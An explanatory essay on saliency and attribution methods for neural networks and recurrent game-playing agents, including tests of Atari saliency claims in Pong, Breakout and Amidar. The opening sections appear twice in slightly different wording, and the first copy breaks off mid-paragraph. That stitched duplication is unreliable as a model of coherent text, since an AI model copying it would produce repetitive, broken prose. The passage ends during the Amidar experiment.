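# Per-input attribution and agents that act over time: memory, delayed reward and planning

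## What attribution measures, and what an agent adds

Attribution methods explain a chosen output of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input affects it. When the input is an image, people usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. Researchers built most of these methods for image classifiers, which take in one picture and return one label. Since the mid-2010s, they have also applied them to agents, which are networks that repeatedly choose an action and receive a new observation, sometimes for thousands of steps. An agent may act on something it received long ago or for a reward that comes much later, so methods built to explain one label for one picture may not carry over.

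### Scoring the pixels of a photograph

An image classifier might sort photographs into a thousand categories by computing a score for each category and returning the one with the highest score. If it labels a photograph of a dog "Pomeranian", attribution is used to identify which pixels account for that answer.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near a given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. The gradient method therefore uses the size of the derivative as the pixel's attribution. For a colour image, it uses the largest value across the pixel's colour channels. Backpropagation,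 which is also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

These maps can help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest, although their network had been trained only on labels, not object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. They had to add a colour-segmentation step because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

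A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is narrower than importance. If the dog's fur is so unmistakable that a slightly different shade would not change the score, the derivative there is close to zero, even though the score might drop sharply if the fur were removed. Smilkov and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that raw gradient maps are also noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick. They reduce the noise by averaging the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at", but a high gradient shows only that the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel.

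Perturbation methods instead make a large change to the input. They alter a region, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across test photographs. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if a ball elsewhere in the picture stayed visible. I think their photograph of a car is more instructive.

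## What attribution measures, and what an agent adds

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a neural network's output. They score each part of the input by how much it affects a chosen output. When the input is an image, people usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. Researchers built most of these methods for image classifiers, which take in one picture and return one label. Since the mid-2010s they have also applied them to agents, which are networks that choose an action, receive a new observation and choose again, sometimes for thousands of steps. An agent may act on something it received long ago, or for a reward that comes much later, so a method for explaining one answer to one picture may not carry over.

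### Scoring the pixels of a photograph

An image classifier might sort photographs into a thousand categories by computing a score for each and returning the category with the highest score. If it labels a photograph of a dog "Pomeranian", attribution is meant to identify which pixels account for that label.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image it can be approximated by one whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. The gradient method therefore takes the size of the derivative as the pixel's attribution (in a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels). Backpropagation, which is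 also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects and entered a 2013 localisation contest, although their network had been trained on category labels and never on object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. They had to add a colour-segmentation step because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

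A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, which is narrower than importance. Suppose the dog's fur is so distinctive that a slightly different shade would not change the score. The derivative there is close to zero, although the score might collapse if the fur were gone. Raw gradient maps are also noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) notes both problems and addresses them by averaging the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. A large derivative is not enough to show that the network is "looking at" a pixel, which is how the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it.

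Perturbation methods instead make a large change to one region of the input, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across test photographs. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball elsewhere in the picture stayed visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". Their results also showed that the region that most strongly activates an internal layer can differ from the region that most affects the output. In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, but the final answer depended most on the wheel.

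Perturbation takes more compute than a gradient because the model has to be run separately for each region. The researcher also has to choose what replaces the region. Grey paint, a blur or the background colour can be used, but each may produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

Covering one region at a time has a further weakness, which a toy case brings out. Let a detector output 1 if at least one of a dog's two ears is visible, and 0 otherwise. Cover the left ear and the output stays at 1; cover the right ear and it stays at 1 again. Both ears score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, repair this by averaging a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features:

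φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The left ear adds 1 when the right ear is absent and 0 when it is present, so it scores one half. The right ear also scores one half, and the two scores add up to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that this is the only additive scoring that has this summing property, gives absent features zero, and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution grows. Twenty regions already have about a million subsets, so in practice people estimate the average by sampling.

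An attribution score is always relative to one input, one output and one kind of change. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) describes eight popular attribution methods, including gradients, occlusion and a Shapley approximation, all as ways of fitting a simple model to the network around a single input. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they consider and how they measure the fit, which helps explain why two of them can disagree about the same prediction.

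### From a picture to a history

An agent receives an observation at each time step; in a video game this is a frame. Its policy, here a neural network, turns what it has received so far into a probability for each available action. The environment responds with a new frame and possibly a reward. The return from step t is the total reward from then on, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

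The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Besides action probabilities, many agents output a value estimate, which is the network's prediction of the return. A saliency map can score how much each part of the input affects either output.

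If the current frame always held everything relevant, an agent would be a classifier with actions for labels. Often it doesn't. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent receives only the view ahead: an image of a door could come from many places, and each place may call for a different action. This condition is partial observability, and acting well under it takes memory. In general, then, the action depends on the whole history of frames and earlier actions:

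aₜ ~ π( · | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ )

A recurrent network stores a hidden state z instead of that list. The hidden state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the network updates at each step from the previous hidden state, the last action and the new frame: zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The network then computes the action probabilities from zₜ.

Single-frame attribution applies a saliency method to the current frame, varying oₜ and holding the function's other arguments fixed. A gradient method differentiates the output with respect to oₜ and treats zₜ₋₁ as a constant, while a perturbation method masks part of oₜ and leaves zₜ₋₁ unchanged. At step 1,000, either method tests only one frame out of a thousand. The scores may be correct for that frame, but the map doesn't show that earlier frames were left out. History attribution also scores earlier frames or events, so it has to follow their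 influence through the hidden state or other memory.

Saliency is a common way to explain what agents do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024. Of these, 54 explain an action by scoring features of the agent's input, and 32 of those use saliency maps. Ten of the 32 produce the maps by perturbation, seven by gradients, and fifteen by attention, where a module inside the network assigns weights to parts of the image and those weights are used as the map. Only 13 papers in the survey explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this is a habit carried over from classifier research, where explanations address either one decision or the whole model.

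Yet Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers often use saliency maps to judge an agent's internal representations and its behaviour over many frames, whereas in vision the aim is to find which pixels mattered for a label. Both fields use the same kind of heat map, but reinforcement learning researchers draw much more ambitious conclusions from it. As of late 2025, the practice was still mostly exploratory. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically and quantitatively.

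### Three questions for a map

**Can the map show a cause that lies in an earlier frame?** *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that isolates memory, the Passive T-Maze. On its first step, the agent sees a signal showing which of two goals holds the reward. It then walks down a long corridor to a junction, where it must turn toward one of the goals. The best policy earns an expected return of 1.0, while the best policy without memory picks the right goal half the time and earns 0.5.

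At the junction, the frame is identical whichever goal is correct. A saliency map of that frame can still highlight the pixels that mark the junction, since without them the agent might keep walking. But no pixel in the frame can explain why the agent turns left rather than right. The cause lies at the start of the corridor, up to 1,500 steps earlier in the longest mazes that Ni and colleagues' agents solved.

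**Can it show why an action is rewarded later?** Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier observations or actions a later reward depends on. In the Active T-Maze, Ni and colleagues move the signal one step to the left of the starting point, so the agent must first walk away from the goals to fetch it. That step brings no advantage in reward until the end of the episode. A map of the first frame can score the pixels that affect "go left", but it doesn't show the later reward that makes going left worthwhile. A map of the value estimate gets a little closer, but the estimate combines all expected future rewards into one number, regardless of their source or timing.

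The experiments are evidence against treating memory and credit as one problem of long time spans. Ni and colleagues trained agents built on transformers, networks that can draw directly on all earlier inputs in their context. The agents handled 1,500 steps of memory in the passive maze but failed the active one at 250 steps, although the two tasks differ in little more than the position of the signal.

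Saulières finds that most saliency experiments on agents used Atari games. Ni and colleagues judge that these games need minimal memory and that their rewards are mostly immediate. So researchers have tried single-frame saliency maps mainly where ignoring the past and the future should matter least.

**Can attribution show a computation about the future that appears nowhere in the input?** Planning means forming candidate sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result. Look-ahead is weaker, requiring only that some internal computation about future moves affects the present one. Even a complete view of the environment doesn't solve the problem for attribution. A chess position contains all the pieces but not the reply a player expects two moves from now, so attribution has no square to highlight for that reply.

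Two chess networks could give the same output for every possible input even though one works through replies move by move and the other has learned the right answer to every position as a pattern. Every gradient, occlusion score and Shapley value would be the same for both, because these methods use only the relation between input and output. Attention maps use quantities inside the network, but they also assign their scores to the input. To tell the two networks apart, one has to examine the computation between input and output.

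### Tools that work inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations. Zeiler and Fergus did an early version of this when they trained linear classifiers on successive layers of their image network. On a set of 101 object categories, accuracy rose from 44.8% with the first layer to 86.2% with the fifth. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it.

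Ablation removes part of a network, typically by setting its activations to zero, and records what stops working. It is imprecise because zeroing a component removes everything the component carried, not just the fact of interest. It can also understate a component's role when backup components take over for the one removed, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes.

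Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also running it on "The Louvre is in", which keeps the grammar and the type of question the same. They then copy selected activations into the Colosseum run and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the results depend on the metric and the choice of altered input.

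With an agent, the different input can be a different history of observations. In the T-Maze, one could take the hidden state from an episode where the signal pointed left, insert it at the junction in an episode where the signal pointed right, and see which way the agent turns. The frame at the junction is the same in both episodes, so any change in the action must come from memory.

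## Saliency maps on recurrent Atari agents

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps to study the strategies that strong Atari agents had learned. They knew of no thorough earlier study of this kind. They found the gradient maps that other researchers had drawn for agents hard to interpret, so they designed a perturbation method and tried it on six games. Their agents had memory, but each of their maps covers a single frame. This mismatch does little harm when a map highlights something, but matters much more when Greydanus and colleagues try to explain why part of the screen stayed dark.

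### The agent and the blur

The agent receives one frame per time step, converted to greyscale, shrunk and cropped to 80 × 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, reduce the frame to 800 numbers. These feed an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer of 256 units, a recurrent layer whose learned gates control how much of its stored contents it keeps and how much new input it adds. A last layer outputs a value estimate and one number per action, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared network, with 20 processes and 40 million frames per game.

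Memory matters even in Pong. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Many Atari agents get around this by taking the last four frames as a single input. An agent that gets one frame at a time has to use its hidden state to work out the ball's velocity.

To score a region, Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information from it without adding any. A grey square brings in edges and a colour of its own, so they used a local blur instead:

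Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here Iₜ is the current frame and A(Iₜ) is a copy blurred with a Gaussian 3 pixels wide. M(i, j) is a bell-shaped mask of weights between 0 and 1, centred on pixel (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result is mostly the blurred copy close to (i, j) and the original frame further away. If (i, j) is on the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smear, which the authors interpret as making the policy less certain of the ball's position.

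The score is half the squared change in the logits:

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖ πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ) ‖²

I₁:ₜ is the sequence of all frames from step 1 to step t, I′₁:ₜ is the perturbed sequence, and πᵤ is the vector of logits. A second map uses half the squared change in the value estimate. The authors centre the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurred versions of each frame. They enlarge the resulting grid to fit the screen, draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red, and play the frames in order as a video.

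Squaring removes the sign, so a map can't show which action a region supports. The method uses logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. In a game with six actions, a blur that raised every logit by 1 would therefore score 3 without changing the agent's behaviour.

### Only the last frame changes

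The definition of the perturbed sequence determines what the maps can show about memory:

I′ₖ = Φ(Iₖ, i, j) if k = t, and I′ₖ = Iₖ otherwise

This is single-frame attribution because the blur changes only frame t. The hidden state still holds whatever the network stored from earlier, unblurred frames. If the ball has been on screen for ten frames and only the tenth is blurred, the network has already processed the ball in nine unblurred frames.

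The code works this way too. A notebook that Greydanus (2017) published under the paper's title takes the hidden state from the recorded step before the one under study. XAITK's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later reimplementation for an open-source toolkit, reloads the same stored state for every blurred version of the frame. The code also discards the hidden state that each blurred frame produces, so a score leaves out any effect of the blur on later actions.

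A stripped-down version of the corridor task from the previous section shows the consequence. An agent receives a cue, x₁ = +1, at step 1, and every later frame is blank, so x = 0. Its hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and follows

hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

and the logit for "turn" is 5h. At step 10 the hidden state is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387, and the logit is about 1.94. If the only other action has a logit of 0, the agent turns with a probability of 87%.

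| Change to the input | Hidden state at step 10 | Turn logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 1.94 | n/a |
| Blur frame 10 anywhere | 0.387 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Remove the cue from frame 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |

Blurring a blank frame does not change it, so the map for step 10 is zero everywhere. Removing the cue gives a score of ½ × 1.94², about 1.88, and brings the probability of turning down to 50%. The zero is correct for frame 10, but it does not mean that the agent turns without a visual reason.

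Watching the whole saliency video doesn't solve this, even though it includes a map for step 1. In the toy agent, that map lights up because the turn logit at step 1 is 5, so removing the cue scores 12.5. But that score measures the cue's effect on the action logits at step 1, and nothing in the video links it to the turn nine steps later. If the network also counts steps and keeps the turn logit at 0 until step 10, the cue has no effect on the logits when it appears, and by the time it does affect them, it is held in memory. Every policy map in the video is then dark, even though the cue decides the turn.

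### What the maps highlighted

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of their strong agents in Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout, using three episodes of 2,000 frames each, and noted by eye what stood out.

In SpaceInvaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The authors could not tell from ordinary play whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or sprayed shots into dense groups. In the saliency videos, one alien became bright in the policy map, the agent fired at it, and the same alien became bright in the value map shortly before the reward arrived. The authors concluded that the agent was aiming. The area above the ship was also bright in both maps, which they thought might help the agent tell whether it had a clear shot.

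In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side, after which the ball bounces around above the wall and collects points quickly. The value map was fairly dim until, within 20 frames, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for the next 70. This surprised the authors, who had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Atrey, Clary and Jensen later tested this reading by changing the game. The map shows that the value estimate suddenly became sensitive to those bricks, and the "mode" is an interpretation of the agent's strategy.

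Saliency maps from saved copies of each agent changed over the course of training. Early maps were diffuse. In Breakout, the policy map later concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the tunnel. In SpaceInvaders, the maps of half-trained agents were brightest around the shield in front of the ship, which fits a policy of staying alive and firing upwards without aiming.

Agents trained on three other games, MsPacman, Frostbite and Enduro, never reached human scores, and the authors used the maps to look for the reason. In MsPacman, the player clears dots from a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps for several partly trained agents were bright on the corridors and dark on both the ghosts and Pac-Man. The authors suggest that the agents inferred Pac-Man's position from the cleared corridors. They then checked the game's rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried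 no penalty. This seems to me a good use of a map, because it led to something they could check independently. A dark ghost alone is weak evidence that an agent ignores ghosts, since a recurrent agent might have stored the ghost's position, but these agents also kept running into ghosts.

### A test with a known answer

Researchers usually can't check a saliency map against the truth, because they don't know in advance what the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues built a case where they did know. They wrote a strong "expert" agent's most probable action into each frame as a row of "hint pixels" along the top, with one pixel position per action. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's actions from these frames, which it could do most easily by reading the hint. They trained a control agent the same way, but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

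After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level in Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps distinguished them in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright for the agents that had real hints.

This is good evidence that the method finds a cause when the cause is in the current frame, but the test suits the method very well. The hint for an action appears in the frame in which the agent chooses that action, it occupies a small area that a blur can spoil, and it changes with the expert's choice, so an old hint stored in memory is a poor replacement. A harder version would show each hint ten steps early. An agent could learn to remember the hint and follow it later, and the hint pixels in frame t would then have no bearing on the action at step t. They would be dark in the saliency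 map for that action, or bright only because new hints disturbed the memory. Greydanus and colleagues did not run a delayed version. The 2017 workshop version of the paper called the test "a good, although contrived, example", and the 2018 version drops "although contrived".

They also used the hint-pixel agents to test whether saliency maps help non-experts. In a survey, 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of the two Breakout agents, first without the maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

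| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Every student saw the plain videos first, so the survey doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of a second viewing. But the students' comments suggest that the maps had an effect, since those who changed their minds generally mentioned that the other agent was attending to "the green dots".

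In a follow-up question, the students said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Once they had the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels for the agent with real hints. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. The researchers think this is because the maps highlighted the paddle, ball and bricks together. So the maps helped the students most when there was one odd thing on the screen to spot, and less when the agent was playing normally.

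### Did the Pong agent need the ball?

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues had guessed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. To their surprise, the saliency video showed that as the ball approached and the agent moved into position, the agent's own paddle was bright and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. After the shot, the ball became the only bright object.

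They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism. The ball and the opponent always respond in the same way, so the agent could learn a precise series of actions that wins the point and had little need to monitor the ball. The 2017 version says the ball is dark "probably because" of this determinism, while the 2018 version omits "probably".

But a ball position held in memory would produce the same map. Let p be the height of the agent's paddle in the current frame, and let y* be a target height stored in the hidden state. The agent moves up or down according to the sign of y* − p. Consider two networks that both work like this:

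- In network A, y* is a habit. The rally always unfolds the same way, so training has fixed the height at which to meet the ball.
- In network B, y* is a prediction, which the network computed from the ball's path over the previous few frames.

Blurring the ball in frame t changes neither network's logits, because neither y* nor p depends on the ball's pixels in that frame. Blurring the paddle changes both networks' logits by the same amount. The two maps match at every pixel, yet network A would miss the ball if it took an unusual path and network B would not. Blurring the ball in the previous few frames as well and recomputing the hidden state would distinguish the networks, because it would change B's target but not A's. Deflecting the ball in flight would also work.

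If the agent were replaying a fixed series of button presses with no feedback, the paddle would be dark too. The bright paddle therefore counts against the most literal version of the memorised-sequence story, though we can't use it to choose between A and B.

Network B is a realistic possibility. Hausknecht and Stone trained an LSTM agent on a version of Pong in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. The agent received one frame per step and still played well, which it could not have done without carrying information about the ball across the gaps. Some of its LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. Training with this flicker strongly encouraged the agent to store the ball's position. Hausknecht and Stone also tested agents that had trained on nine games without flicker, adding it only at test time. All of them got worse, but the recurrent agents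 kept more of their scores than agents that used stacked frames. These results show that a recurrent network can carry information across frames, but not whether the agent of Greydanus and colleagues did.

It is also unclear how deterministic the game was. The 2017 notebook loads "Breakout-v0". According to Farama's documentation for these environments, Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. To prevent this, the "v0" versions repeat the previous action 25% of the time instead of taking the agent's choice. According to Farama's page on Pong, "Pong-v0" also randomly varies the number of frames between decisions. If the Pong agent trained on that version, a fixed sequence of actions would soon have stopped matching the game. An exact forecast of the ball's path would also have become inaccurate, although a network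 can correct a forecast as new frames come in.

Later work from the same laboratory is the best support for the determinism explanation. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted trained recurrent policies into finite-state machines by forcing the hidden state and the frame features into a limited set of discrete codes. After they merged equivalent states, a Pong policy with a perfect score of 21 needed only three states and ten kinds of observation. This policy needed no memory, because its next action depended only on the current observation. The Bowling policy's actions did not depend on the screen. The policies for Breakout and SpaceInvaders, two of the games for which Greydanus and colleagues had explained agents with single-frame maps, used both memory and observations.

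The Pong policy probably works without memory because Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games. A single frame doesn't show the ball's velocity, but if every rally follows one of a few fixed courses, the ball's position is usually enough to identify the moment in the rally, and therefore the velocity.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) took this further by removing branches from such machines and checking whether the score dropped. Their Pong policy also won its points with a kill shot. It had one state where the observation affected what came next, which it passed through once per point. An attribution map for this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The researchers examined the frames and found that the ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even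 rounds, and that the policy used this difference to choose between near-equivalent loops of actions. When they removed all the loops except one, the agent still scored 21 without using the screen.

So an agent can beat deterministic Pong with a fixed sequence of actions, as Greydanus and colleagues suspected. Their 2018 saliency maps did not highlight the ball, which they took as a sign that the agent had little need of it. But the maps for the later policy did highlight the ball, even though that agent didn't need it. Danesh and colleagues conclude that people's intuitions about the role of salient objects can be badly wrong, and that attention maps applied to recurrent policies give no insight into how those policies use memory.

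The claim that the agent had overfitted to its opponent has held up better than the separate claim about the ball. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports a similar kill shot from an agent trained with a different algorithm. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that beat an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random play when the opponent tracked it only part of the time.

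One reason for such failures may be that the opponent's paddle shows where the ball is. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) hid the opponent from a Pong agent whose saliency maps had looked sensible, and the agent could no longer catch the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) note that maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would assume that the agent follows the ball. Even though these agents had no recurrent memory and took only four stacked frames as input, the maps did not show what role each object played, and the researchers had to alter the game to find out.

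### Shrinking the memory by 1%

Greydanus and colleagues knew that their maps left out memory. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) called this a "major limitation" of the technique and used the velocity of the Pong ball as the example. Their paper includes a small experiment on memory.

An LSTM's long-term store is a vector called the cell state. Its entries have no positions on the screen, so they can't be blurred locally. The researchers instead shrank the whole vector by 1% at a given time step, left the frame unchanged, and measured the change in the policy with the same kind of score. This slightly reduces the weight of memory relative to the new frame. Plotted over time, the score shows when the policy is sensitive to its memory. It peaked just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but showed no clear pattern in SpaceInvaders.

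In the toy corridor agent, shrinking the stored number by 1% before step 10 lowers the turn logit by about 0.019, for a score of about 0.00019. The score is tiny because the change is, but it isn't zero, so the test detects a dependence on memory that the blur missed. It can't identify where the stored number came from, because a cue of −1 at step 1 would give the same score, as would a weaker cue of 0.43 at step 9. In Pong, the test would also detect a target height held in memory whether it was habitual or predicted from the ball's path.

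Greydanus and colleagues also raised a more basic doubt, that the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance just before contact, when a small difference in the paddle's movement decides whether the agent hits the ball. The peak would then reflect the timing of the game and provide little evidence about memory. One control would be to shrink the 800 numbers that encode the current frame by 1% at the same steps. If the resulting score peaked in the same place and by a similar factor, the memory result would be much less interesting. They report no such comparison. They call their results preliminary and suggest that understanding memory may take very different tools. Gradients traced back through the hidden state are one candidate, because they can give each earlier frame its own score.

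## Testing saliency claims by changing the game in Breakout and Amidar

Many Atari agents have no hidden state. Their whole input is a short stack of recent frames, so a saliency map can cover everything they use. Researchers can still misread such maps. Atrey and colleagues collected claims that people had made about agents based on saliency maps, then tested three claims of the same kind by changing the game and found that none held up as stated.

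### What researchers had claimed

Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents. Eleven of these used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the papers treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on. They also offered an explanation of the behaviour in 40 of the claims, and reported a further experiment for only three.

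Some of the claims would be hard to test. An agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had supposedly noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it had not. Another agent, playing the racing game Enduro, supposedly "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly overtaken enough cars. Atrey and colleagues suspect that people assume the network plays as they do, sorting the screen into balls, paddles and enemies.

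Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including those about the dark ball in Pong and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout. None of these had a follow-up experiment. The hint-pixel test had checked the saliency method, not these interpretations.

Later papers often quote the survey's figure of 7% (3 out of 46), but the rate depends on whether one counts claims or papers. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from a single 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, which interpreted one frame after another from three games and tested none of the interpretations. Two of the 11 papers did some follow-up, a higher but still low rate. The follow-ups needed little equipment. For instance, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

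### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game stores a state that includes the position of every object, the bricks still standing and the score. It draws each frame from that state, and the network turns the frames into an action. Saliency methods alter the pixels after the game has drawn them. This often produces an image the game could never draw, such as one with a smeared ball, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it handles real frames.

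Atrey and colleagues changed the game state and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set every part of the state. They sort changes into these types:

- A distortion alters the pixels but leaves the game state alone. Most saliency methods do this.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study. If one mirrors the wall in Breakout, a tunnel through it is still a tunnel.
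- A "fat-hand" change alters the concept along with other things. Teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy at once.

To test a claim about tunnels, one needs a semantics-preserving change. One also needs a claim precise enough to fail, for which they propose a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and that the agent therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. If that is right, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as bright on the saliency map.

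The agents were convolutional networks trained for 40 million iterations with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm from the previous section. Atrey and colleagues made three kinds of map for each experiment: gradient maps, the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency maps. The object saliency method comes from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018). It finds whole objects on the screen, paints over one at a time in the background colour and measures the change in the network's output.

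### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first experiment began with a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the tunnel moved to the other side but the bright pattern did not. They then mirrored the ball and paddle too, so that the agent faced the original situation with left and right swapped. The pattern still did not reappear.

They also slid the wall sideways a few pixels at a time. The tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map as the wall moved left and brighter as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The saliency around the tunnel still depended on its location. They concluded that when an observer sees a tunnel form and the map light up, the two events are correlated, but the location may be responsible for both.

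This result is strong evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim reliably at a tunnel in one familiar place. The experiment also used a different agent from the recurrent one Greydanus and colleagues studied, so the result casts doubt on their interpretation but does not settle what their agent did.

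### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's sprite. This is odd because a person could play well without looking at the score. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move on a memorised route. The second is plausible because the game is deterministic, so if the agent always takes the same route, each score corresponds to one point along it.

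They wrote false numbers into the display in four ways, played 50 games with each and followed the first 1,000 steps. At each step they measured how much the reward so far and the saliency of the display differed from normal play. The table gives the correlation between these two differences.

| What the display showed | Object maps | Blur-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| Score reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
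| New random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Count down from 3,000 by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

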